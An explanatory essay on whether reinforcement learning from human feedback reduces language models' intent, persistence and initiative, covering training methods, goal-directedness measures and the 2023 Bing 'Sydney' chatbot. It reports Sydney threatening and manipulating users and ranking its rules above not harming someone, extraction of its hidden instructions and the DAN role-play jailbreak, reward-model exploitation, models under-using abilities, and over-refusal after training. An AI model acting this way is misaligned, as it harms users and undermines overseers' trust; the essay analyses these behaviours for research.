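# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models less agentic?

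## How a base model becomes an assistant, and what counts as agentic behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its replies. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT in 2022, and developers have used some form of it to train most leading chatbots since then.

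Researchers and users disagree about how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects a model's agency, roughly the extent to which the model acts towards goals instead of only answering. Some think RLHF removes intent, persistence and initiative that less-trained models showed. Others think it makes models more goal-directed, or that it changes only the character a model plays. Still others think the models stayed much the same while their users grew accustomed to them. Judging between these claims requires knowing what the training consists of, since RLHF is one of several stages. It also requires definitions that two people could apply to the same transcript with the same result.

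### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) but has not been trained as an assistant. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the name George W. Bush, then carries on with the sort of material that surrounds such sentences on the web, including the governor of Florida in that year, an executive order on faith-based organisations, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday.

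Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same Llama base further, gets the same prompt and replies in two sentences. It names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and then stops. The difference between the two outputs comes from post-training, the general name for any training done after a model has learned to predict text. RLHF does not account for all of that difference.

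Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies. The training task is still next-token prediction, but the trainers now count errors only on the reply, not the prompt. They also wrap every message in a fixed format, the chat template, which labels it as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. An example reply to the president prompt might contain only the name and a marker that ends the turn. In an exercise that Lambert sets his readers, a small base model with about a billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps of SFT alone, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops.

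In imitation training, the model sees one reply at a time and does not learn which of two acceptable replies is better. Preference training adds that information. For example, the fine-tuned model might answer the president prompt once with only the name and once with the dates of both terms as well, and a labeller picks one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labellers choose the best of four continuations. They asked for choices instead of scores because people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores and comparisons were almost as useful in their synthetic tests.

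The trainers then fit a reward model to these choices. It reads a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the reward r. The usual assumption, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the longer answer scores 2.0 and the bare name 0.5, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the longer one is about 82 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. Training raises the score of the reply the labeller chose relative to the other.

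The reward model learns how labellers actually choose, which can differ from what the designers intended. When Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human judgements to train models to summarise articles, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and some labellers seem to have checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The judgements were also noisy. On two of the tasks, the researchers themselves agreed with one another on about 60 per cent of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

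In the reinforcement learning step the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text that the labellers saw. It also helps to preserve variety in the replies, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note, and keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

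In standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one reply. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the model's reply. This matters for the later argument about persistence, because a remark that would help three turns later is rewarded only if the labeller foresees the benefit. Trainers can model longer conversations, but this is not part of the standard method.

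Rafailov and colleagues showed that trainers can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the comparisons. For each reply in a pair, it computes the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the new model and its probability under the starting model. It then adjusts the new model so that this figure is higher for the chosen reply than for the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Both RLHF and DPO use judgements by people or other models about which reply is better, and the term "preference training" covers both.

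Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement with an automatic check. For the president prompt, a program could look for the words "George W. Bush" and return 1 if it finds them and 0 otherwise. The bare name and the courteous two-sentence answer would both get 1, so this kind of reward doesn't distinguish between the differences in manner that preference training shapes. Trainers mostly use RLVR for mathematics and code. In Lambert's examples, a program checks whether a model's answer for the sum of the primes below 20 is 77, or tests a model's Fibonacci function against known values. The model attempts each problem many times, the update favours the attempts that passed, and training repeats the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Several developers also drop the KL penalty in this stage, which lets the model move further from where it started.

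The proportions of these ingredients have changed a good deal since 2022, as the figures that Lambert gives for three well-documented recipes show.

| Recipe | Imitation | Preferences | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | about 10,000 examples | reward model on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 | none |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | about 1 million examples | about 1 million pairs | about 10,000 prompts |
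| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | over 100,000 reasoning samples at the start, about 800,000 examples later | part of the final stage | a large run before the second round of imitation, and part of the final stage |

By 2026 some developers were training separate specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then training one final model to reproduce them all. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. The differences between a base model and a released assistant therefore reflect everything in the table and sometimes more. Comparing the two can show that post-training changed some behaviour, but to attribute the change to human preferences, a researcher needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between the stages.

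### Intent, persistence and initiative in a transcript

A person's intent is a state of mind, which nobody can read off a transcript. But an observer can assume a goal and check whether that assumption predicts what happens next. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss a definition of this kind by MacDermott and colleagues, under which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming that it optimises for that goal. In the standard example, assuming that a mouse in a maze is after cheese predicts its path if it turns towards the cheese at every fork, but not if it wanders at random.

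*Apparent intent* is behaviour that an observer can predict well by assuming the model has a goal that the user did not give it. To measure it, the observer writes down the supposed goal, uses it to predict the model's next several replies, and compares the accuracy of those predictions with the accuracy of predicting that the model will do as the user asks.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report something close to a laboratory case of apparent intent. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to a goal square. In one version the grid also contained a key but no door. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of 100 runs, and 75 per cent of the moves that departed from the best route went towards it. In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the model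 collected a key that lay on one of them in about 67 per cent of runs. An observer who assumes that the agent is after keys will predict some of these moves better than one who knows only the instruction. This is enough for apparent intent in the sense used here, but it is weak evidence that the model was pursuing keys. Its success rate in the first version was still 98.9 per cent, and the key probably distracted it because it had met many puzzles in which keys matter.

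Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no attribution of goals to a system can be objective. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering counts as optimal pursuit of cheese. If it does contain cheese, the same path fits several goals, such as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or ending hunger. On their account, a score reflects how well a formal model fits the system it describes. This objection weakens any claim to have found *the* goal of a language model. It is less of a problem for comparisons, because an observer can fix one list of candidate goals in advance and test which of two checkpoints those goals predict better.

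*Persistence* is continuing towards a goal, either the user's or one the observer has inferred, after an obstacle, a refusal or a change of subject. An observer should record how many further attempts the model makes after the setback and how long they go on. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) test persistence in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by having a model build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapses at a preset height, and the model may start again or give up. Raw counts can mislead, because in another of their tasks, which required the same action many times, weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating it mechanically. The observer should therefore also note whether later attempts differ from earlier ones or respond to what went wrong.

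*Initiative* is asking, proposing or doing something useful that nobody requested. The observer records each act that no instruction called for, and then the user or an independent judge decides whether it helped. The second step is necessary because some unrequested acts, such as Llama's aside on plant breeders' rights, don't help.

An invented conversation shows that the three can occur separately. A user asks an assistant with a search tool for a train from Leeds to York that arrives before nine on 25 December, and the search fails. Suppose the assistant repeats the search with the stations' full names, tries another timetable site, and finally reports that it found nothing. It has persisted towards the user's goal, but it has volunteered nothing, and everything it did could be predicted from the request. If it instead gives up after the first failure, but points out that trains do not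 run on Christmas Day and asks whether the 24th would do, it has shown initiative without persistence.

Apparent intent can also occur alone. An assistant might report the failure, make no second attempt, and recommend a particular hotel in York, then repeat the recommendation when the user asks about trains on the 24th and on the 26th. Assuming that it is trying to fill a room predicts these replies better than the user's requests do. But the assistant isn't persistent, because it never brings up the hotel again once the user mentions a sister in York with a spare bed, and its recommendations were of no use to anyone.

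### A measure of goal-directedness

Everitt and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, set out to measure something narrower, goal-directedness, which they define as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Earlier measures tended to equate this with success at the task, so a strong model using only part of its ability could score higher than a weak one using all of it.

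Their method needs a task that breaks down into parts. In the simplest one the model sees three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It may measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading carries a random error of about a tenth of the block's height, so a good estimate takes several readings. The researchers first gave each model the measuring job alone and recorded how far its estimates fell from the truth. Then they simulated a builder with exactly that skill. The simulation added errors of the recorded size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that looked tallest, and noted how high the resulting tower really was. Ten thousand repetitions gave the result that the model could expect if it measured as carefully within the larger task as it had in isolation. The score compares this figure with what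 the model in fact built:

GD = (A − B) / (C − B)

Here A is the model's average result, B is the average result of choosing at random, and C is the average result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and a score of 0 means it did the same as chance. A negative score means it did worse than chance, and a score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

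With three blocks of 9, 8 and 7 centimetres, the possible two-block towers measure 17, 16 and 15 centimetres, so random choice gives an average of B = 16. If a model measures blocks well enough when tested on that alone for the simulation to give C = 16.9, but its real towers average 16.6, its score is (16.6 − 16) / (16.9 − 16), or about 0.67. A model that measures less accurately, for which the simulation gives C = 16.6, could build towers of the same average height and score 1, because unlike the first model it left none of its measured ability unused.

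The other tasks are similar but have more parts. In one, the model must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which requires it to think of possible divisions, evaluate them and choose the best. In another, the model carries out its chosen plan while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupt the reports from the environment. The last task combines all of these parts, including noisy measurement.

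Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. None reached the maximum on the two tasks that involve measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came too close for the data to show whether they fell short. Several models did reach it on the task of dividing blocks with known heights. The typical failure was taking too few measurements. Every model took fewer readings per block when the estimate was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

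The growing length of the text in front of the models does not explain most of their shortfall. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single long conversation, they generally performed better than on the undivided task. The models also ranked in roughly the same order from task to task. The falling-tower test of persistence gave a similar order, apart from the Gemini models. This similarity is some reason to think that the score reflects a trait of the model and not an accident of one puzzle.

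The measure relies on a model trying harder at a small job than at a large one. A model that held back equally on both would look less able than it is, and would score 1. The results also cover only tasks with toy blocks, and they leave out models that reason at length before acting, because those models kept inventing the environment's responses.

Two further limits matter for RLHF. The score covers only goals stated in the prompt, so it does not measure apparent intent. All eight models were also finished assistants, so the results do not compare models before and after RLHF. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would compete with patient measuring. Post-training could plausibly lower the score this way, but they did not test this, and they left fine-tuning for goal-directedness to future work.

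### Ability, propensity and character

Measuring goal-directedness depends on the distinction between capability and propensity, which matters throughout the dispute. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it "*tends* to do". An assistant that stops after one failed search may not know what else to try, or it may know but seldom act on it, and the transcript looks the same in both cases. Arghal and colleagues similarly argue that repeated failure may show a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They therefore also examined their grid-walking model's internal activity, from which they could recover a rough map of where the model and the goal were.

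A simpler way to separate ability from propensity is to change the instructions without changing the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer did not matter. The weights were the same throughout, so at least that part of the variation was due to propensity. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below the level its measured abilities would allow. If behaviour that seems to have vanished in training returns under a new prompt, the ability survived, but if it does not return, the ability may still be there and a different prompt might be needed to elicit it.

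*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds two cautions. First, tests of propensity often confuse it with capability or with rules that make a model refuse, so an assistant that declines a task on policy grounds may look passive. Second, too much of a tendency can harm results, as can too little, so the paper's statistical model gives each task a lower and an upper bound on the tendency it calls for. For example, trying again helps the user after a network error but not after the user has said no. A drop in persistence after training could therefore be a loss or an improvement, depending on how persistent the model was before.

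Post-training may affect a model's propensities more than its abilities. Lambert has long described it as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the base model already has. He now thinks this holds mainly for lighter training recipes and fits less well where developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning. If he is right, a modest round of preference training would leave most abilities in place and change how often the model uses them, while a long run of RLVR might add new ones.

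A transcript also doesn't show whether a behaviour belongs to the model or to a character in the text. Chat templates let a developer put an instruction before the conversation, and Lambert gives the example of a chatbot told to answer in the style of a pirate. The pirate is a character, and so is the helpful assistant that answers when there is no such instruction. The model is the network that produces the text for both. If the pirate refuses over many turns to reveal where his treasure is, an observer can fairly attribute persistence to the pirate, but not necessarily to the model, because the same network may reveal the location at the first request if the instruction is changed.

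## Bing's chatbot of 2023 and the claim that human feedback removes intent

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and many users thought it had intentions of its own. ChatGPT did not give that impression, and some observers concluded that RLHF explained the difference. Bing's chatbot could search the web during a conversation. In its launch post of 7 February, Microsoft described the chatbot's model as more powerful than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Users soon discovered that the chatbot also went by "Sydney", an internal code name, and that it could be quarrelsome.

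One of them asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool. As Fortune (2023) reported, the chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, because the current date, 12 February 2023, was before its release date of 16 December 2022. It then insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and wrote "You have not been a good user". Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected this exchange and others in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. He could not be certain that every screenshot was genuine, but he thought their shared quirks, such as repetition, would be hard for a person to fake.

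Some exchanges were more threatening. Marvin von Hagen published the chatbot's hidden instructions on Twitter, and a few days later he asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweet, called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", and wrote that its rules mattered more than not harming him. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, it said it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife.

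Microsoft responded within days by limiting each conversation to five turns. The chatbot also began to end conversations when a user mentioned feelings or the name Sydney, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings*. Admirers had cited its habit of ending conversations as a sign of agency. After these restrictions, the chatbot might have ended a conversation only because Microsoft had programmed it to.

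### The request to translate a tweet

In the case most relevant to agency, a user took a tweet about Sydney, cut out the part that mentioned the chatbot, and asked the chatbot to translate the rest into Ukrainian. It searched for the text without being asked, identified it as a tweet about itself, and refused to translate it because the tweet was offensive. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, another LessWrong post from that month, describes this as more agency than its writer had expected from a language model.

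The refusal meets the definition of apparent intent, because an observer would have predicted it by assuming that the chatbot was protecting its reputation, but not by assuming that it would do as the user asked. The case is weaker evidence of the other two traits, initiative and persistence. The chatbot searched without being asked, but the search did not help a user who wanted a translation, so it does not count as initiative. A single refusal is not persistence either. The argument about the date of the *Avatar* film is a better example, since the chatbot held to its claim after the user objected.

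A commenter under the same post questioned whether the search showed anything, since Bing seemed to run a search on most of what users typed and may have done so automatically here. The writer replied that the conversation log displays each search, and that many messages did not trigger one. The commenter accepted this but thought the system might have a low threshold for searching, which this text crossed. Nobody outside Microsoft could settle the question, because it depends on how the software passed messages to the search engine.

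### Gwern Branwen's explanation

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about machine learning, proposed an explanation in a comment under Hubinger's post. He suggested that Sydney was built on an early GPT-4 model that OpenAI had not yet released, rather than on ChatGPT, and that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned it on example dialogues. If so, Sydney had gone through supervised fine-tuning but little or no RLHF.

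On his account, the two kinds of training make a model behave differently. A base model can imitate almost anyone who writes online, including people who sulk, threaten and manipulate. Fine-tuning on dialogues teaches it to hold a conversation but doesn't train it to stop imitating those people. The model therefore answers helpfully in a normal conversation but continues a quarrel if the conversation turns into one.

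Errors also build up in a model trained only by imitation. It learns from other people's replies, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Once it writes a strange reply, that reply becomes part of the text it must continue, and the next is likely to be stranger. RLHF scores the model's own replies, so it can learn to recover. Branwen thought this difference was why ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner after an odd turn, while Sydney drifted further away. It would also explain why shorter conversations helped, and why Sydney fell into repetitive phrasing that human raters would have marked down.

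His other evidence was his belief that Microsoft had too little time to recreate OpenAI's RLHF process, and that OpenAI would not have shared the data and code for it. The argument about time is weaker than it looks, as he partly acknowledged, because Microsoft's chief executive had seen the model in the summer of 2022. OpenAI could also have given Microsoft a model that had already gone through RLHF.

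Branwen also relied on a presentation by Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering team for responsible AI. She said that Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour "through fine-tuning". She also described a simulator in which the model posed as a hostile user and held thousands of conversations with Bing. The model then sorted the results using guidelines from linguists. She did not mention human comparisons or a reward model, and Branwen thought a team that had done something as difficult as RLHF would have talked about it. He also took the simulator as a sign that the model misbehaved easily, but Bird spoke only of *potentially* harmful conversations and did not say how many went wrong. "Fine-tuning" is also ambiguous, because many researchers use it to mean any further training of a finished model, including RLHF.

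The *Wall Street Journal* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing. OpenAI had reportedly pointed out the risks of building a chatbot on an unreleased GPT-4 without more training, and said that reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time. Branwen took this as proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. The report suggests that the model was unfinished but doesn't specify which training was missing.

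### What Microsoft confirmed

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote that users of the Bing preview had already experienced "an early version of this powerful model". GeekWire and Fortune (2023) quoted the sentence. Branwen then added to his comment that he had been right, and that Sydney's identity as a GPT-4 model without RLHF "has now been confirmed".

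That was only half true, because Mehdi confirmed that the model was an early GPT-4 but did not say how it had been trained. Later in the same comment, Branwen wrote more carefully that OpenAI had *perhaps* supplied a copy from before any RLHF, and that the model had received "little or no" RLHF.

Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on the Bing team and often answered questions on Twitter, explained on 1 March 2023 that Bing's new choice of conversation styles involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", along with different prompts. Branwen inferred from this that the earlier Bing had not used RLHF. But the remark would also fit if Microsoft had used RLHF from the beginning and was now using several versions of it. Microsoft had written in its launch post that the model took "key learnings and advancements" from ChatGPT, which may or may not have included ChatGPT's preference training.

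The evidence makes it likely that Sydney had less preference training than ChatGPT, but does not establish that it had none. The programmer Simon Willison introduced Branwen's comment as speculation, though it matched some of his own suspicions. A reader commenting on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the episode later complained that neither company had ever explained what went wrong.

### From Sydney to a general claim

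The view that RLHF removes intent, persistence and initiative can be called the suppression claim. It grew out of scattered remarks about Sydney and ChatGPT and seems to have no single founding statement. Branwen wrote that ChatGPT behaved like "a slavish bureaucrat" and that supervised tuning gave a model no incentive to behave that way. A commenter on Hubinger's post wondered whether other chatbots were so sycophantic because RLHF had kept them from acting like Bing. Some users complained that Microsoft had "lobotomised" Sydney, although they were reacting mostly to new instructions and limits on conversation length.

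Put together, the remarks amount to an argument of this kind:

1. Sydney showed apparent intent and persistence, and ChatGPT did not.
2. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and Sydney went without it.
3. No other difference between the two accounts for the contrast.
4. RLHF therefore removes these traits, and later chatbots lack them because developers trained them in the same way.

Sydney and ChatGPT did behave differently, but the evidence does not show how often. People shared the worst conversations, while most users, according to Parakhin, sent only one to three messages. One person who used Bing for a week for searches and friendly talk reported a single defensive exchange, but a participant with long experience of such models found Sydney's hostile reactions unusually consistent. Users provoked these reactions without describing the behaviour they wanted, whereas ChatGPT generally turned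 malicious only when asked to play a villain.

Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it was not a base model. Microsoft had adapted it for conversation and search, and Branwen's own theory depends on supervised tuning. At best, the comparison is between a model with supervised tuning alone and one with supervised tuning followed by RLHF, so it can't show that base models have intent which post-training removes. Sydney's manner might equally have come from the dialogues used to tune it. If so, a model tuned on different dialogues would have had no such manner for RLHF to remove.

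Branwen's account of Sydney also does not establish the suppression claim, because it could be entirely correct even if RLHF did not make models less goal-directed. He described ChatGPT as an agent that reinforcement learning had trained to earn reward, and a base model as something that imitates every kind of agent without being one in the same sense. On this view, RLHF removes a range of voices, some of them wilful, and leaves a model that is in one respect more like an agent.

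### Other explanations for Sydney's behaviour

The argument also requires that nothing else explains the contrast, and participants in these discussions suggested several things that might.

Hubinger suggested that Sydney ran on a larger model than ChatGPT and that such agentic failures are harder to train out of larger models. He called this "the scary hypothesis". Microsoft's confirmation that the model was GPT-4 supports this idea as much as it supports Branwen's. The product's history also fits Hubinger's hypothesis. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature on earlier models in India in late 2020. Parakhin recalled that the first version used an older language model, Turing-Megatron, and that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without complaints of this kind. If he was right, the hostility may have begun with OpenAI's model. But a new model would have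 needed new tuning, so the timing doesn't distinguish the effect of size from the effect of training.

Another possible explanation, which Branwen included in his theory, is web search. Bing's software added search results to the model's input before it replied. When von Hagen asked what the chatbot thought of him, the results included his tweet exposing its rules. As reporters and forum users wrote about Sydney, later searches would have given the model descriptions of a hostile, emotional chatbot to continue. Branwen warned that anyone testing Sydney after 16 February 2023 should allow for this, because Bing had begun to retrieve his comments.

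This feedback may have strengthened the character, but press coverage cannot have created it. Mollman (2023) reported in *You are irrelevant and doomed* that Sydney had rattled users months before the public launch. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had insulted them, refused to accept feedback, and become fixated on a battle between its creator and a rival AI called Sophia. Willison (2023) pointed out that this was a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sydney was not yet famous, so a search could not have found press coverage of its behaviour, although it could have found other material that provoked the chatbot.

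The hidden instructions probably also mattered. In the versions that users extracted, the chatbot was named Sydney but had to identify itself as Bing Search and keep the name Sydney secret. One commenter thought the instructions also included one to resist manipulation, which would help explain why the chatbot treated questions about its rules as attacks and kept calling the rules "confidential and permanent". Branwen distrusted the extracted text, partly because some versions mentioned commands that no such model could carry out, but a Microsoft spokeswoman told *The Verge* that one set of instructions was genuine. However, a confidentiality rule does not explain why the chatbot declared its love or argued about what year it was.

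The commenter who doubted the significance of the unrequested search also reported that code-davinci-002, a base model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, had refused a similar request when given a similar prompt. The report deserves limited weight because it included no transcript and no count of how often the model refused. If it is accurate, a model can refuse this way without being as large as GPT-4 or tuned on Microsoft's dialogues. The refusal fits the suppression claim in that the model had no RLHF. But it also suggests that a refusal can come from predicting how a character with the prompt's instructions would respond, which makes the tweet case weaker evidence that the model involved had a goal.

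Another commenter suggested that Microsoft or OpenAI had used RLHF on Sydney but had trained it toward the wrong personality. The raters might have had different instructions from those who worked on ChatGPT, or might have rewarded a chatty, emoji-filled style that brought other traits with it. Nothing in the public record shows that this happened, but if RLHF can produce a Sydney as well as a ChatGPT, its effect on apparent intent depends on which replies the raters prefer. Branwen thought the character came from old chatbot dialogues, so he too believed that the choice of examples had shaped it.

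Parakhin gave a simpler account of the long quarrels. Bing's software did not mark clearly enough who had said what, so after many turns the model confused the user's messages with its own. If the conversation so far was an argument, it predicted more argument, and sometimes it wrote what the user might say next. The model could then seem persistent just by continuing a pattern, without having a goal. This explains the drift in long conversations better than the refusal to translate a tweet, because the user had not started a quarrel in that case.

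Separating these explanations would require comparing the same GPT-4 model with and without RLHF, using the same instructions and search results. Neither company has published such a comparison. Newer base models are a poor substitute because their training text includes accounts of Sydney. In August 2024, a user got the base version of Llama 3.1 405B to produce a Sydney-style rant about Kevin Roose, but the model could have learned the style from those accounts.

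### Whether the intent was the model's

The commenter who reported the code-davinci-002 refusal made the strongest objection to the suppression claim. They accepted that Sydney behaved as though it had aims, but argued that a character can have intentions that the model producing it lacks, much as the pirate with the treasure may be stubborn when the underlying network is not. As evidence, they noted that users could still get Bing to play other characters, including one called DAN that made far less effort to be liked. If the model itself were using Sydney's childlike manner to win people over, it should not have dropped that manner so easily when given a different prompt.

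The same commenter thought that Microsoft had probably not used RLHF, and that RLHF would have been better at dampening Sydney's style. So one can agree that RLHF suppresses a character like Sydney while denying that it removes any intent from the model.

A small test by readers of Hubinger's post shows how poorly the character's words could predict its actions. One reader proposed telling the chatbot that reading the name of the lead actor in *Transformers* would drive the user to suicide, then bringing up attacks on its instructions, a subject that usually angered it. A chatbot that wanted to hurt its enemies could do so by giving the name. Another reader tried about five such conversations. The chatbot never gave the name, and in most of them it became annoyed and ended the conversation. Five conversations are very few, and Microsoft had apparently just introduced the ability to end them,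 but anyone who took the earlier threats as statements of intent would have expected the chatbot to give the name at least once.

Other participants thought the distinction between character and model would matter less once a model could act. If a program carries out whatever a model writes, a threat made in character can lead to the same harm as a sincere one. Sydney did not carry out its threats because it could do little besides search and reply.

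## How preference training can reduce initiative

Sydney and ChatGPT differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of RLHF, so it is better to start with the training objective, which has an exact solution. The solution shows how preference training can nearly eliminate a habit such as asking questions, and how the same procedure could make the habit more common with different raters. Only experiments can determine which effect real raters have. Researchers have compared models before and after preference training, counted questions in logs of real conversations, and changed what the training rewards.

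### How a reward changes the frequency of a habit

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model gives reply y to some prompt with probability p(y), the new model gives it with probability q(y), and the reward model scores it r(y), this quantity is

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

where the sums run over all possible replies. To find the maximum, give each reply the weight p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) and call the total of all the weights Z. Dividing each weight by Z turns the weights into probabilities:

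q*(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Since r(y) is β times the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), the quantity to maximise equals

β log Z − β KL(q, q*)

Z depends only on the starting model, the rewards and β, so changing the new model doesn't affect it. The KL term is zero when q and q* are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible new model is therefore q*, which gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(reward/β). DPO has the same objective, so its ideal result is the same.

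Suppose 20 per cent of a model's replies to vague requests take some initiative, such as asking what the user meant, and the other 80 per cent simply answer. If raters score the replies with initiative 1 point lower and β is 0.5, the weight of those replies is multiplied by e^(−1/0.5), or about 0.135. Their weight falls from 0.2 to 0.027 while the weight of the other replies stays at 0.8, so their share falls to 0.027 / 0.827, or about 3 per cent. If raters score them 1 point higher, their weight grows by a factor of about 7.4 and their share rises to 65 per cent.

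Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 point means that raters choose the higher-scoring reply about 73 per cent of the time, a clear but not overwhelming preference. When β is small, a much weaker preference has the same effect.

| Reward for initiative, relative to a plain answer | β | How often raters choose the reply with initiative | Share of replies with initiative after training |
|---|---|---|---|
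| −1 | 0.5 | 27% | 3% |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 45% | 14% |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 45% | 3% |
| 0 | any | 50% | 20% |
| +1 | 0.5 | 73% | 65% |

With β at 0.1, if raters choose the question 45 times in 100, the trained model asks one only 3 times in 100. Training can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict any particular model's behaviour, because real training runs stop short of the exact solution and a well-chosen question would score better than a needless one.

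The formula has no built-in bias against initiative. The share moves in whichever direction raters prefer, and stays where it was if they are indifferent. The same holds when the reward comes from an automatic check. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer questions that had an answer, and to decline the others and say what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became much more cautious. This version handled unanswerable questions best, but it also refused many questions that it could have answered. When the penalty was added to the reward, the model went back to answering such questions.

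### Why raters may prefer an answer to a question

A clarifying question doesn't help the user until the next turn. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot how long a football match lasts, and 60 mean association football while 40 mean the American game. Answering "90 minutes" satisfies 60 people immediately, whereas asking "Which kind of football?" satisfies nobody at first but lets the chatbot give nearly all of them the right figure once they reply.

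In standard preference training, a rater compares the two replies without seeing the rest of the conversation. One reply answers the question, and the other gives no information about football matches. A rater who had association football in mind will find the answer correct, and one who had American football in mind might still prefer the reply that attempts an answer.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this way of collecting preferences leads annotators to favour "complete but presumptuous answers". It also points out that developers often combine several annotators' judgements by majority vote. In the football example, this would reward the model for answering as if everyone meant association football.

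Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, a study of chatbots that make recommendations. They argue that a model that learns from single turns will choose whatever is most useful immediately, even when asking a question would serve the user better over the whole conversation. They add that annotators have to guess what the user wanted, and may prefer longer and more detailed replies than the user would.

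Vague requests are common. Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that more than 23 per cent lacked information needed for a good answer. One user, for example, asked about a friend who barely talked to them any more. GPT-4 answered directly far more often than not, whether a query left out a lot or nothing.

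Both groups conjecture that single-turn rating makes chatbots answer vague requests too readily. The behavior would look the same if a chatbot had learned it from its example dialogues, or from the articles and answers in its original training text. Telling these causes apart requires comparing models from different points in training.

### Grounding before and after preference training

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, made such a comparison. Linguists use the term *common ground* for what the participants in a conversation know and assume together, and *grounding* for the work of establishing it. Shaikh and colleagues counted three grounding acts:

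- A *clarification* resolves a possible misunderstanding of something already said. When a student says she is the leader of her class, her teacher might ask whether she means head girl.
- An *acknowledgement* signals understanding and does nothing else, as with "I see".
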